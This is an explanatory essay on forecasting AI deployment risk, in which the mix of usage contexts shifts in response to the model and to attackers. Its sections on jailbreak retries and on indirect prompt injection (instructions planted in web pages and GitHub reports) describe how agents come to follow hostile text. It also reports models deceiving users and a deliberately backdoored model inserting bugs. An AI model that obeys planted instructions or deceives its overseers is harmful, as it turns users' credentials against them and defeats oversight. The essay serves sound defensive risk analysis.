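# AI deployment risk when the mix of situations responds to the model

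## Risk as a weighted average, and why the weights can move

Deployment risk is the harm that an AI system may do once people use it for real work. Before a release, developers test a model for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the people it works for, and much of this testing uses difficult or hostile prompts chosen to provoke failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that such tests can show that a failure is possible while giving little idea of how often it will happen in ordinary use.

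Developers want that frequency so they can compare a candidate model with the one it would replace, decide whether to release it, and later check their forecast against the logs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra includes one such comparison. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result applies to the mix of work that OpenAI's own staff bring to a coding tool, and a different mix could give a different ratio.

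The simplest forecast multiplies the number of queries by the probability that a single query ends in failure (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). But a single probability combines situations in which the same model behaves very differently. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 to forecast how often OpenAI's newer models would fail in ChatGPT. The old chats were a poor guide to the work of agents, which are systems that carry out many steps with software tools. For the six kinds of failure most connected with agents, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds.

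So the estimator splits the traffic. A deployment context is a kind of situation in which people use the system, such as ordinary chat or an unsupervised agent run. The context weight, w, is the share of all tasks that fall in that context. The deception rate, r, is the probability that the model deceives the people it works for in one task there, and a task in which it does so counts as one incident. The overall risk per task is then a weighted average:

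R = Σ (w × r), summed over all contexts.

### An invented fleet

The numbers in the table are made up to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. They describe a model that handles 1,000,000 tasks a day in three contexts. In supervised coding, a person reads and approves what the model does. In the unsupervised runs, the model works alone and holds credentials, which are passwords or keys that let it change real systems.

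| Deployment context | Context weight | Tasks a day | Deception rate | Expected incidents a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 90% | 900,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |
| Supervised coding | 9.9% | 99,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Unsupervised runs with credentials | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| All tasks | 100% | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 34,600 | 28.9 |

These rates are plausible. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, according to Transformer's 2026 news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That category is broader than deception, and the figure falls between the fleet's two coding rates. The chat rate of 1 in 100,000 is close to the limit of what a developer can measure by sampling, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior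 before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Unsupervised runs are one task in a thousand but account for a third of the incidents. The three contexts contribute almost equally, so a 10% error in any one weight shifts the total by about one incident a day. A large proportional error is most likely in the weight for unsupervised runs. Suppose the developer estimates the weights from a random sample of 10,000 tasks. The sample should contain about 9,000 chats, give or take 30, an error that moves the forecast by 0.03 incidents a day. It should contain about ten unsupervised runs, give or take three, an error that moves the forecast by three incidents a day.

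Counting every task in the logs would remove the sampling error but not classification errors. Suppose that in 1% of the "supervised" coding sessions the user clicks approve without reading anything. Those 990 tasks belong with the unsupervised runs, and if the model deceives people in them at the unsupervised rate, they produce 9.9 incidents instead of the 0.1 in the table. The total rises from 28.9 to 38.7. An auditor who looked only at the weight of supervised coding would see 9.8% instead of 9.9%, a difference that would seem minor.

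The table counts every incident equally, whether the model lies about having read a web page or hides that it deleted a customer's records. To estimate expected harm, a developer would also multiply each row by a severity, which would probably increase the unsupervised runs' share of the total even further.

The other simplification is that each rate is itself an average over the tasks within its context. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes experiments in which the language model Grok-3 wrote 25 new versions of harmful queries, and rewording alone could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So if people in the chat context start to phrase things differently, that context's deception rate can change while its weight stays at 90%.

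### Change from outside and change from the model

The forecast depends on the weights that will hold after the release, but the developer has the weights from before it. Weights can change exogenously, in ways that would have happened whatever model the developer deployed, or endogenously, because of the deployed model or people's reactions to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, uses a hospital as an example. An ageing population changes which patients arrive, and this change is exogenous. A system that predicts which patients need urgent care may also change when people arrive, and that change would be endogenous.

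For a general-purpose AI model, the outside causes include seasons and news events, which Williams and colleagues list among the reasons usage changes. Suppose that in a holiday week the invented fleet loses half of its supervised coding, while chat and the unsupervised runs continue as before. Incidents fall from 28.9 to about 24 a day, and the rate per million tasks falls by about 13%. A developer that had released a new model the previous Friday might well attribute the drop to it.

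The weights change only when use grows unevenly across contexts. If use doubles in every context, the weights stay the same and incidents double to 57.8 a day.

Some evidence suggests that this background movement is large. Williams and colleagues compared how much measured rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week during one model's deployment with how much they changed between models. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the variation within a deployment was larger, but for the most changeable kinds, the change between models was larger. They note that OpenAI also altered system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) during those weeks, so not all of the variation came from users. Even so, a change in the measured rate between two releases is weak evidence about the newer model.

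In practice the two kinds of change arrive together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mix at time t as a blend:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t

Here θ is the deployed model, D(θ) is the mix of situations the model brings about, P_t is a mix that outside forces set, and α_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on P_t. The overall mix depends entirely on the model when α_t = 0 and not at all when α_t = 1.

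Suppose the unsupervised share of the fleet's runs rises from 0.1% to 0.25% after a release. The formula allows two explanations. The whole rise could be outside drift, with α equal to 1. Or the outside share could have stayed at 0.1% while the model pulls towards 0.4%, with α equal to one half. Both give exactly 0.25%, so we can't tell from the observed share which is correct. The difference matters because withdrawing the model would undo the rise in the second case but do nothing in the first.

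The two kinds are also harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. A software firm may build a connector that lets AI models read its customers' calendars because it had long planned to, or because the new model is the first that can use one reliably. The definition depends on what would have happened without the model, which nobody observes.

### The distribution map

If the mix of situations depends on the model, estimating risk requires a way to represent that dependence. Researchers who study predictions that change their own targets use a function called the distribution map, which gives the mix that would follow from deploying each possible model.

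*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of a navigation app used at the end of a concert. The main road is partly blocked, so the app recommends a small country road as the fastest way home. Much of the crowd follows the advice, and the country road jams. The app's forecast was right for the traffic when it was made, but became wrong once drivers acted on it. An app that spread the same crowd over several roads would have produced different traffic. The distribution map pairs each app with the traffic it would lead to.

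Some forecasts instead help make themselves true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares traffic predictions with video recommendations. A site that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The prediction then comes true partly because the site acted on it.

For the invented fleet, the map takes a model and returns three weights. For the current model it returns 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. For the next model it returns something that the developer has not seen yet. With m standing for the deployed model, the estimate becomes

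R(m) = Σ (w(m) × r(m)), summed over all contexts,

so that the model now appears twice, once in how it behaves and once in where people use it. The earlier formula is the special case in which the map returns the same weights for every model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this quantity, which their field calls performative risk, into the new model's risk on today's mix of situations and the increase or decrease in risk caused by the mix shifting. The split is a tautology, as they say, but it shows that a test on old traffic leaves out the second part.

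Suppose the next model halves the deception rate in every context. On today's mix of tasks, it would cause 14.45 incidents a day, down from 28.9. Now suppose that coders, pleased with the model, stop supervising 3,000 of their 99,000 daily sessions. Chat then causes 4.5 incidents a day, supervised coding 4.8 and unsupervised runs 20, for a total of 29.3. The new model causes slightly more incidents than the old one because 0.3% of tasks are no longer supervised.

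Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes the same pattern. The company judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also thought it likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. Its staff had found the model reliable, so they used it broadly, often giving it wider powers and checking on it less often than they had with earlier models. The report compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because skilled guides are trusted with harder climbs. Anthropic does not quantify the two effects, so the report supports the direction of the shift but leaves its size open.

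A situation's weight can also start at zero. Anthropic describes an exercise in which it deliberately trained a model to slip bugs into code, but only after the model had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The company's pre-release audit missed the behaviour, although its monitoring of live use detected it. Anthropic's own staff did not use models in the way that would trigger it, so a model with this flaw would have done no harm of that kind among them unless, say, a new tool changed how they worked. In the weighted average, a high deception rate in that situation would add nothing to the risk until such a change raised the situation's weight above zero.

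The mix of situations responds to the model through three mechanisms. Attackers search for situations in which a model fails and create them on purpose, so a context that honest users almost never reach can become the one an attacker uses every time. Users change what they ask for and how closely they supervise as they learn what a model can do. Agents create many of the situations they face next, because every file they edit and every message they send changes the setting for the next step.

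The distribution map is general enough to cover all three, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it already covers deliberate attacks on a model. Because it is so general, the map doesn't predict how the mix will change. In its basic form it also has no memory, so the same model always produces the same mix, whereas users who had a bad experience with one release may stay wary of the next.

OpenAI accepts that any release will shift the inputs a model receives, especially if users adapt to what the new model allows. Before a release, a developer can measure how often each kind of input occurs with its old model, but it has to guess these weights for the new one. After the release, it can measure the new weights, but it can't observe what would have happened that week had the old model stayed in place. If it decides not to release a model, it never observes the weights that would have followed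 the release.

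## Attackers who choose the situation

Honest users bring a model whatever work they have, but attackers want it to fail. If attackers know the context where the model fails most often and can reach it, they will submit all their tasks there.

Any mix of contexts gives an average of the contexts' rates, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. It equals the largest number only when all the weight sits on the worst context, which is the mix an attacker would choose. So if a share a of all tasks comes from attackers who pick the worst context, and honest users supply the rest in their usual mix, the risk per task is

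R_a = (1 − a) × R + a × r_max

where r_max is the highest deception rate in any context.

In the invented fleet, R is 28.9 incidents per million tasks, and r_max is 10,000 per million, the 1-in-100 rate of the unsupervised runs. If attackers send 1% of tasks (a = 1%), each million tasks produces about 129 incidents, 100 from attackers and 28.6 from honest users. An attacker's task is 346 times as likely as the average honest task to end in an incident, so attackers account for half of all incidents once a reaches about 0.29%.

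Attackers who choose the situation change which repairs are worth making. If the developer makes chat and supervised coding perfectly safe but leaves the unsupervised runs alone, incidents among honest users fall by almost two thirds, from 28.9 to 10 a day. With 1% attackers, the total falls only from 129 to 110 a day.

The formula describes the most effective attackers, who know which context is weakest and can reach it. If half of them wrongly believe that supervised coding is the weakest, the total is 79. Access matters even more. A stranger usually can't start an unsupervised run inside a company and give it the company's passwords, so r_max should cover only the contexts that attackers can reach. If they could reach only ordinary chat, where the rate is 10 per million, their tasks would fail less often than the average honest task, and the risk per task would fall slightly.

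Attackers at the 1% level would add 10,000 unsupervised runs a day to a context that normally has 1,000. A developer watching the weights would notice this increase, but only after the attack had begun.

### Retries and search

In the analysis so far, the failure rate in each situation has stayed fixed while the mix of situations changed. Attackers can also raise the failure rates by retrying and by looking for requests that work better.

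If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)^k. A hundred attempts give a 63% chance at the fleet's worst rate of 1%, and a 0.1% chance at the chat rate of 1 in 100,000. An attacker needs 69 attempts at the worst rate, or about 69,000 in chat, for an even chance of success.

Retrying doesn't change the expected number of incidents per task, since a hundred tasks with a 1% incident rate still produce one incident on average. But it matters when an attacker needs only one success, such as getting a password, and loses little by failing if nobody blocks the account. For harm like this, the developer should estimate how many attackers will succeed at least once.

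That estimate is harder than the formula suggests, because some requests nearly always fail and others nearly always work. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 attempts per request to predict what share of harmful requests would get at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts.

Two simple forecasting methods err in opposite directions. The first assumes that every request has the same success rate per attempt. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, that rate is about 0.9%, and the forecast is that 99.99% will succeed within 1,000 attempts, which is too high if some requests are much less likely to succeed than others. The second measures each request's own rate and extrapolates it. A request that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding within 1,000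 attempts, but an 82% chance of failing in all of the first 100. If it does fail in all 100, this method estimates its rate as zero and forecasts that it will never succeed.

The researchers' method, SABER, assumes that the rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It fits the curve to the number of successes for each request and allows for the luck in those counts. With B_n standing for the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

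B_N ≈ 1 − (1 − B_n) × (n / N)^α

The parameter α reflects how many requests have success rates close to zero. When α is small, there are many such requests, and the share that has not yet succeeded shrinks slowly as attempts increase. With α at 0.4, a value Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, making ten times as many attempts cuts that share to about 40% of what it was. So if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, about 84% succeed within 1,000.

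Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attack methods, two target models and two ways of judging the answers. Across the twelve combinations, SABER's forecasts missed the true share by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the second shortcut's missed by 12.04. SABER's worst miss was 6.05 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true share was 88.6%. One attempt per request also proved a poor way to rank attacks. Against one of the models, a method that did worse than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

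Both targets, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, are small, older models, and attacks on them often succeeded. On a stronger model, most requests might never succeed in 100 attempts. That result is compatible with a true rate of zero, but also with a rate of 2% or 3%, at which the request would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula that allows for requests that can never succeed, but the developer still has to estimate how many there are. They also warn that the fitted parameters are specific to the chosen set of requests and may change if the requests change, which is a serious limitation when attackers choose the requests.

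Attackers can search for the situations within a context where the model fails most often. Failure rates can vary widely within a context, as in the Grok-3 experiments, where rewording alone produced large shifts. Suppose that 95% of the fleet's unsupervised runs almost never go wrong and the other 5% go wrong 20% of the time. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who finds the bad 5% gets a rate of 20%. With a at 1%, the fleet then has about 2,030 incidents a day instead of 129. At that rate, attackers would cause half of all incidents by supplying one task in 6,900.

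r_max depends on how finely the estimator divides the traffic, but R doesn't. Splitting a context in two leaves the overall average unchanged, but at least one half will have a rate as high as the original or higher. An estimate of r_max is therefore limited by how thoroughly the developer searched, and attackers may search harder.

### Writing for someone else's agent

In a direct attack, the attacker types the requests as the user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, file or message and waits for someone else's AI system to read them. Google draws the same distinction in its April 2026 post *AI threats in the wild* and adds that the system may silently follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

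A direct attacker changes the weighted average by adding tasks to the traffic, while an indirect attacker changes it by turning some honest tasks into attacked ones. The limit on access mostly disappears for indirect attackers, because a stranger who couldn't start an unsupervised run inside a company can still write something that the run will read, and the run uses the victim's credentials. But the attacker can't control whether any agent reads it, and can't attack more tasks in a context than there were honest tasks to begin with.

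For planted text, the expected number of incidents in a context is therefore the number of tasks, times the share in which the agent encounters the text, times the share of those in which the agent follows it.

Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured the last two factors separately. They gave 16 models tasks in a simulated world of nine apps and planted an unrelated instruction in a record that someone other than the user could edit. In runs that also contained three other kinds of problems, such as a failed write to an app, the planted text reached the agent 56% of the time, and agents that read it followed it 19.5% of the time. Reporting only the overall rate at which agents followed the instruction, about one run in ten, would have counted agents that never saw it as having resisted it.

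The researchers planted the text themselves, so the 56% is the chance that an agent opens the record containing it, not an estimate of how often agents meet attacks in real use. Models that solved more tasks in the clean world also came across more of the planted text, so a more capable agent could meet more attacks even if attackers changed nothing.

Suppose 1% of the fleet's unsupervised runs, or ten a day, encounter planted text. If agents follow it 19.5% of the time, it adds about two incidents a day. If every run encounters it, it adds 195. The attacker also doesn't have to retry, because each agent that reads the text is another attempt. If each agent has a 1% chance of obeying a planted page, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first hundred to read it will do so, with no further work by the attacker.

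### How common planted instructions are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for planted instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages, including some found through two catalogues of internet-connected servers.

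Dividing those totals gives about 13 instances per million addresses, which is slightly too high because some 3,300 of the instances came from the server catalogues, where the researchers retrieved only entries that already matched a phrase. The archive alone gives about ten per million.

Many of the instances aren't attacks in the usual sense. Thousands are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to identify automated visitors. The largest group, about 8,500, is meant to make the system produce junk. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

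To test the texts, the researchers gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary of each page, 5,200 trials in all. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small open models reached 8% when the page came as plain text, while closed commercial models followed the instruction in 0.6% of trials overall. Some of the low figures reflect input errors. About a quarter of the trials that used the raw server response failed because the input was too long, so the model returned nothing and could not follow the instruction.

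Google scanned several monthly editions of the same archive and reported that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so it is hard to judge how much of the rise might be noise. It found little sophistication and described many of the cases as experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It expects the scale and sophistication to grow because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers' own AI tools make attempts cheaper. If Google is right, the attackers' share a depends on the deployed model.

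None of these figures measures how often agents encounter planted instructions. Suppose each of the fleet's 1,000 daily unsupervised runs reads 50 random web pages. At ten instances per million pages, the fleet would encounter one about every two days. If an attacker then plants instructions in a single page of documentation that every run consults, the count across the web rises by only one, but the fleet encounters planted instructions 1,000 times a day.

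Agents don't pick pages at random either. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted text was less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most common on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job listings and shopping had higher rates even among popular sites, so an agent that applies for jobs probably meets more planted text than one that checks bank accounts. Another research group, cited in a study of GitHub, found hidden instructions in about 1% of résumés, several hundred times the rate on the open web.

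The counts are also lower bounds. Neither scan covered email, private documents or pages behind a login, which include most social media. Both relied on known phrases, so they would miss an instruction in new words. In the GitHub study, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) tried a similar list of phrases on a month of GitHub posts. This left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing prompt injection. They then switched to looking for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to AI agents. That method doesn't depend on wording, but it misses instructions that human readers can see.

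GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and anyone with an account can file a bug report that a project's AI agents may read. Among 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments, Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. Most were instructions from projects to their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one in every 3.3 million items.

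The attackers chose where to write, so the agents they targeted faced a higher risk than that near-zero average suggests. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific kind of agent that the project ran, such as one that sorts incoming reports. Nine named the agent's own tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's configuration first. Nineteen were posted to projects run by six large technology companies. When the researchers checked in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still there, unaltered.

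Nakibly and Babo then replayed the attacks offline against five models. Four never carried out an instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model, followed the instructions in eight of the 43 attacks (19%), seven of which targeted agents that sort reports. Small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that has to read every new report, so a company that tested only its strongest model would miss what may be its worst context.

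These replays and the 13-model trials are static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks not revised for the models being tested. Adaptive attackers study the system and change their methods in response to its defences. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had found near-zero rates. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) averaged about 92% success against defended web agents. That figure applies once an agent has reached a page that the attacker partly controls, so it informs the last factor of the product but not the first two. A developer with only static results should treat them as a lower bound on the success rate of a determined attacker.

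### Where attackers go after a fix

After developers fix the context where the model fails most often, attackers can move to the context with the next-highest failure rate. Replaying the old attacks would show a large gain because the replay doesn't account for this move.

In the original fleet, attackers would gain little by moving to a different situation. Suppose the developer cuts the deception rate of unsupervised runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Supervised coding also has a rate of 1 in 10,000, so moving there would not help them.

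Now add a fourth context, an agent that reads messages from the public. It handles only ten honest tasks a day and has a deception rate of 0.8%, so it contributes 0.08 incidents a day and would be easy to overlook. With 1% of tasks coming from attackers, the same fix looks like this:

| Incidents a day | Honest users | Attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 28.7 | 100 | 128.7 |
| After it, if attackers stay | 18.9 | 1 | 19.9 |
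| After it, if attackers move to the public inbox | 18.9 | 80 | 98.9 |

A test on the old traffic would forecast an 85% drop in incidents, but if attackers move to another context, the drop is 23%. The fix lowers attackers' incidents only by *a* times the difference between the highest rate before the fix and the highest rate after it. The next-best context for attackers therefore limits the gain, even if the repair is complete.

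If attackers already use the context that works best for them among those they can reach, moving can't make them more successful. Real attackers may not have searched that thoroughly, so a fix could push them to a context that works better. Lia and Roy Dipta found that planted instructions made agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed when the text was in an email, and 24.3% when it was in a text message. Attackers who used email out of habit, and lost it, might move to a channel that works much better. The low sophistication that Google reported suggests that many attackers could still improve in this way.

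Displacement may also be incomplete. Some attackers will give up if the next-best context isn't worth the effort. If half of them quit and the rest move to the public inbox, the fleet has about 59 incidents a day. The censuses count planted texts and don't follow individual attackers after a defence changes, so they can't show what share would move. Gavish (2026), drawing on experience on the defending side, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company solves once.

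Displacement favours repairs that work in many contexts at once. If the developer halves every deception rate, including the one for the public inbox, the total falls from 128.7 to 64.3 wherever the attackers go. That is a larger reduction than the hundredfold improvement in the worst context gives once attackers have moved. Nakibly and Babo's study includes some advice of this kind. It recommends that agents which read public reports hold no passwords and have no power to change anything beyond what the job requires. An attacker may still get such an agent to misbehave, but would gain much less.

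## Putting probabilities on an attacker's choice

To judge how many attackers a fix will drive elsewhere, a developer has to forecast what attackers will choose. After the attacks of September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which power grids, bridges and ports to protect, and terrorism analysts argued over whether attackers' choices could be forecast.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

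The national laboratories that advised the department proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had first used for accidents at nuclear reactors. For terrorism, analysts multiply three numbers:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. The fleet's weighted average has almost the same form: the share of attackers' tasks in a context corresponds to threat, the deception rate to vulnerability, and severity to consequence.

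Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the three factors. Suppose an AI agent falls for 2% of attacks on half of all days and for none on the other days, so its average vulnerability is 1%. If attackers send 50 tasks every day, the formula correctly gives half an incident a day. If they can tell the days apart, they will send 100 tasks on each weak day and none on the others. The average threat and vulnerability are unchanged, so the formula still gives half an incident a day, but the actual average is now one.

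Cox also objected that the three inputs are subjective and ambiguous, that the resulting risks don't add up across targets, and that risk scores can't show how best to divide a budget. A score ranks targets by their current risk, but a budget should go where each dollar removes the most risk. Cox instead recommended two-level optimisation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that gives the defender the best result.

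Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities, arguing that expected losses are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows. On this view, a probability for a terrorist's action is the same kind of thing as a probability for an earthquake. Brown and Cox (2011) set out to refute that claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

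### Forecasts that attackers can read

Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they are probably too hard, and so chooses the middle one. The forecast is self-defeating, since the attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

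Another attacker, unsure which attacks would work, tries whichever one the defender's analysts rate most likely to succeed. Their ranking is then a self-fulfilling forecast of the attacker's choice, and a random ranking would be just as accurate. The analysts could produce the same ranking for both attackers, so its accuracy depends on how each attacker uses it.

A review from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center replies that this kind of objection assumes attackers know how the defender assigned the probabilities. The reviewers add that the objection, taken to its conclusion, would rule out calculating any probabilities. Analysts would then fall back on qualitative judgements, which the reviewers regard as implicit probabilities. They prefer to state an initial belief openly and update it as evidence arrives.

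The reply has some force against the two ranking examples, which work only if the attacker has seen the ranking. But AI developers publish some of their test results, so attackers can read part of the forecast. Brown and Cox also give an example in which the attacker never sees the defender's analysis.

### The two-target example

An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides know that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with 0.6. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The choice of defence doesn't change the attacker's plans, because the attacker cares only about success and these defences reduce deaths but not the chance of success.

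Without further information, the attacker picks B, and the defender should protect B heavily. But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 0.6 probability that it would, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise, with probability 0.4, the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending B alone then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

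If the attacker can research both targets and prefers A when both would work, the probabilities change again. Brown and Cox calculated the savings in the middle row of this table, and the other savings follow from the same figures.

| What the attacker can learn first | Probability of attack on A | Probability of attack on B | Lives saved by defending B | Lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
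| Nothing that would change the choice | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

(One sentence in the paper prints 1 instead of 0 as a possible probability for A, but the paper's own list has 0.)

All three pairs of probabilities fit what the defender knows about the targets. They differ only in what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox call such a collection an uncertainty set and recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which in this example is splitting.

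A defender could also assign a probability q to the attacker being able to do research. Suppose that only B can be researched. Defending B saves 540,000 lives whatever q is, and splitting saves 480,000 + 96,000q, so splitting is better when q is above 62.5%. The defender can still use probabilities, but the important one is about what the attacker can learn.

The last case has the fewest attacks, because 28% of the time the attacker learns that neither attack would work and gives up. Brown and Cox therefore call it the least risky for the defender. But every attack that goes ahead in this case succeeds, so the expected loss without any defence is 720,000 lives. That is the same as when the attacker can research only B, and more than the 600,000 when the attacker can research nothing.

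Past records can similarly mislead the defender. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B. A's rate is higher because elite attackers made nearly all of the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all of the B attacks. Both groups succeeded more often with B, elite attackers 91% of the time rather than 50%, and ordinary attackers 10% rather than 5%. If the defender responds to the record by strengthening A and everyone moves to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An AI developer could make the same mistake by ranking contexts by how often logged attacks succeeded in them, since the log also reflects who chose to attack where.

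Ezell answered in a letter that analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox responded that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim.

The counterexample is sound, but it doesn't rule out assigning probabilities to attackers' actions. The 0.4 and 0.6 in the middle row are ordinary probabilities based on what the defender knows, as Ezell and colleagues would want. Brown and Cox got them by working through the attacker's decision. An expert who simply guessed the probability of an attack on B would have had no reason to choose 0.6.

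### Solving the attacker's problem many times

Adversarial risk analysis turns that reasoning into a general method. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe an analyst who takes the defender's side and treats everything the defender doesn't know about the attacker as a random quantity. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, write the method out as an algorithm and apply it to attacks by an organisation's own staff. In outline:

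1. Write down the attacker's decision: the possible actions, the chance that each succeeds, what success is worth and what each action costs.
2. Put a probability distribution on every value that the defender doesn't know.
3. Draw one value from each distribution and find the best action for an attacker with those values.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which an action comes out best is the estimated probability that the attacker will choose it.

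The defender repeats this analysis for each defence it is considering and picks the one with the best expected result. If the attacker can't see the defence, the defender also has to model what the attacker believes about it, and perhaps what the attacker believes about the defender's beliefs. Attackers can usually try out a deployed AI system before committing to an attack, so a developer can often skip modelling these beliefs.

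The invented fleet gets 10,000 attack tasks a day, the 1% share used earlier. Each success is worth G to the attacker. Supervised coding is free to use and succeeds once in 10,000 tasks, so it is worth 0.0001G per task on average. Chat is worth less. Unsupervised runs succeed once in 100 tasks, but the attacker has to get access to them, perhaps by buying a stolen login. The developer doesn't know what this costs and assumes it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.02G per task.

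An attacker with cost c chooses the unsupervised runs if 0.01G − c is more than 0.0001G, so c must be below 0.0099G. This holds for 49.5% of the assumed range, and a simulation with 10,000 draws would give the same share, give or take half a percentage point. At 49.5%, 4,950 tasks go to unsupervised runs and cause 49.5 incidents, while the other 5,050 cause about half an incident, for a total of about 50. The developer doesn't need to know G in dollars, because only the ratio of cost to gain matters.

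If the developer halves the deception rate of unsupervised runs to 1 in 200, the attack is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.0049G. The share of attackers who choose these runs therefore falls to 24.5%, and incidents fall to about 13.

| Attackers' incidents a day | Before | After halving the worst rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attacker uses the worst context | 100 | 50 |
| Attackers weigh costs, but don't reconsider after the fix | 50 | 25 |
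| Attackers weigh costs and reconsider after the fix | 50 | 13 |

The fix cuts incidents by about three quarters because attacks on that context become rarer as well as less successful. The lower success rate deters some attackers, so threat depends on vulnerability, which is the correlation Cox complained about. When attackers' costs are spread evenly from zero, the number of attacks is roughly proportional to the success rate, so the number of incidents is roughly proportional to the square of that rate.

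Deterrence is this strong only because the attackers who leave have no good alternative. Suppose they can also use the public inbox from the previous section, which has a 0.8% rate and no set-up cost. Before the fix, only the tenth of attackers with costs below 0.002G target unsupervised runs. After the fix, all attackers use the inbox, and the total falls only from 82 incidents a day to 80.

The spread of costs matters as much as the average. If the developer had replaced the distribution with its average of 0.01G, it would have predicted that no attacker would choose unsupervised runs, and it would have forecast one incident a day instead of 50. Banks and colleagues similarly criticize game theory because its solutions often rest on single best guesses about the opponent's values and can change sharply when those guesses do.

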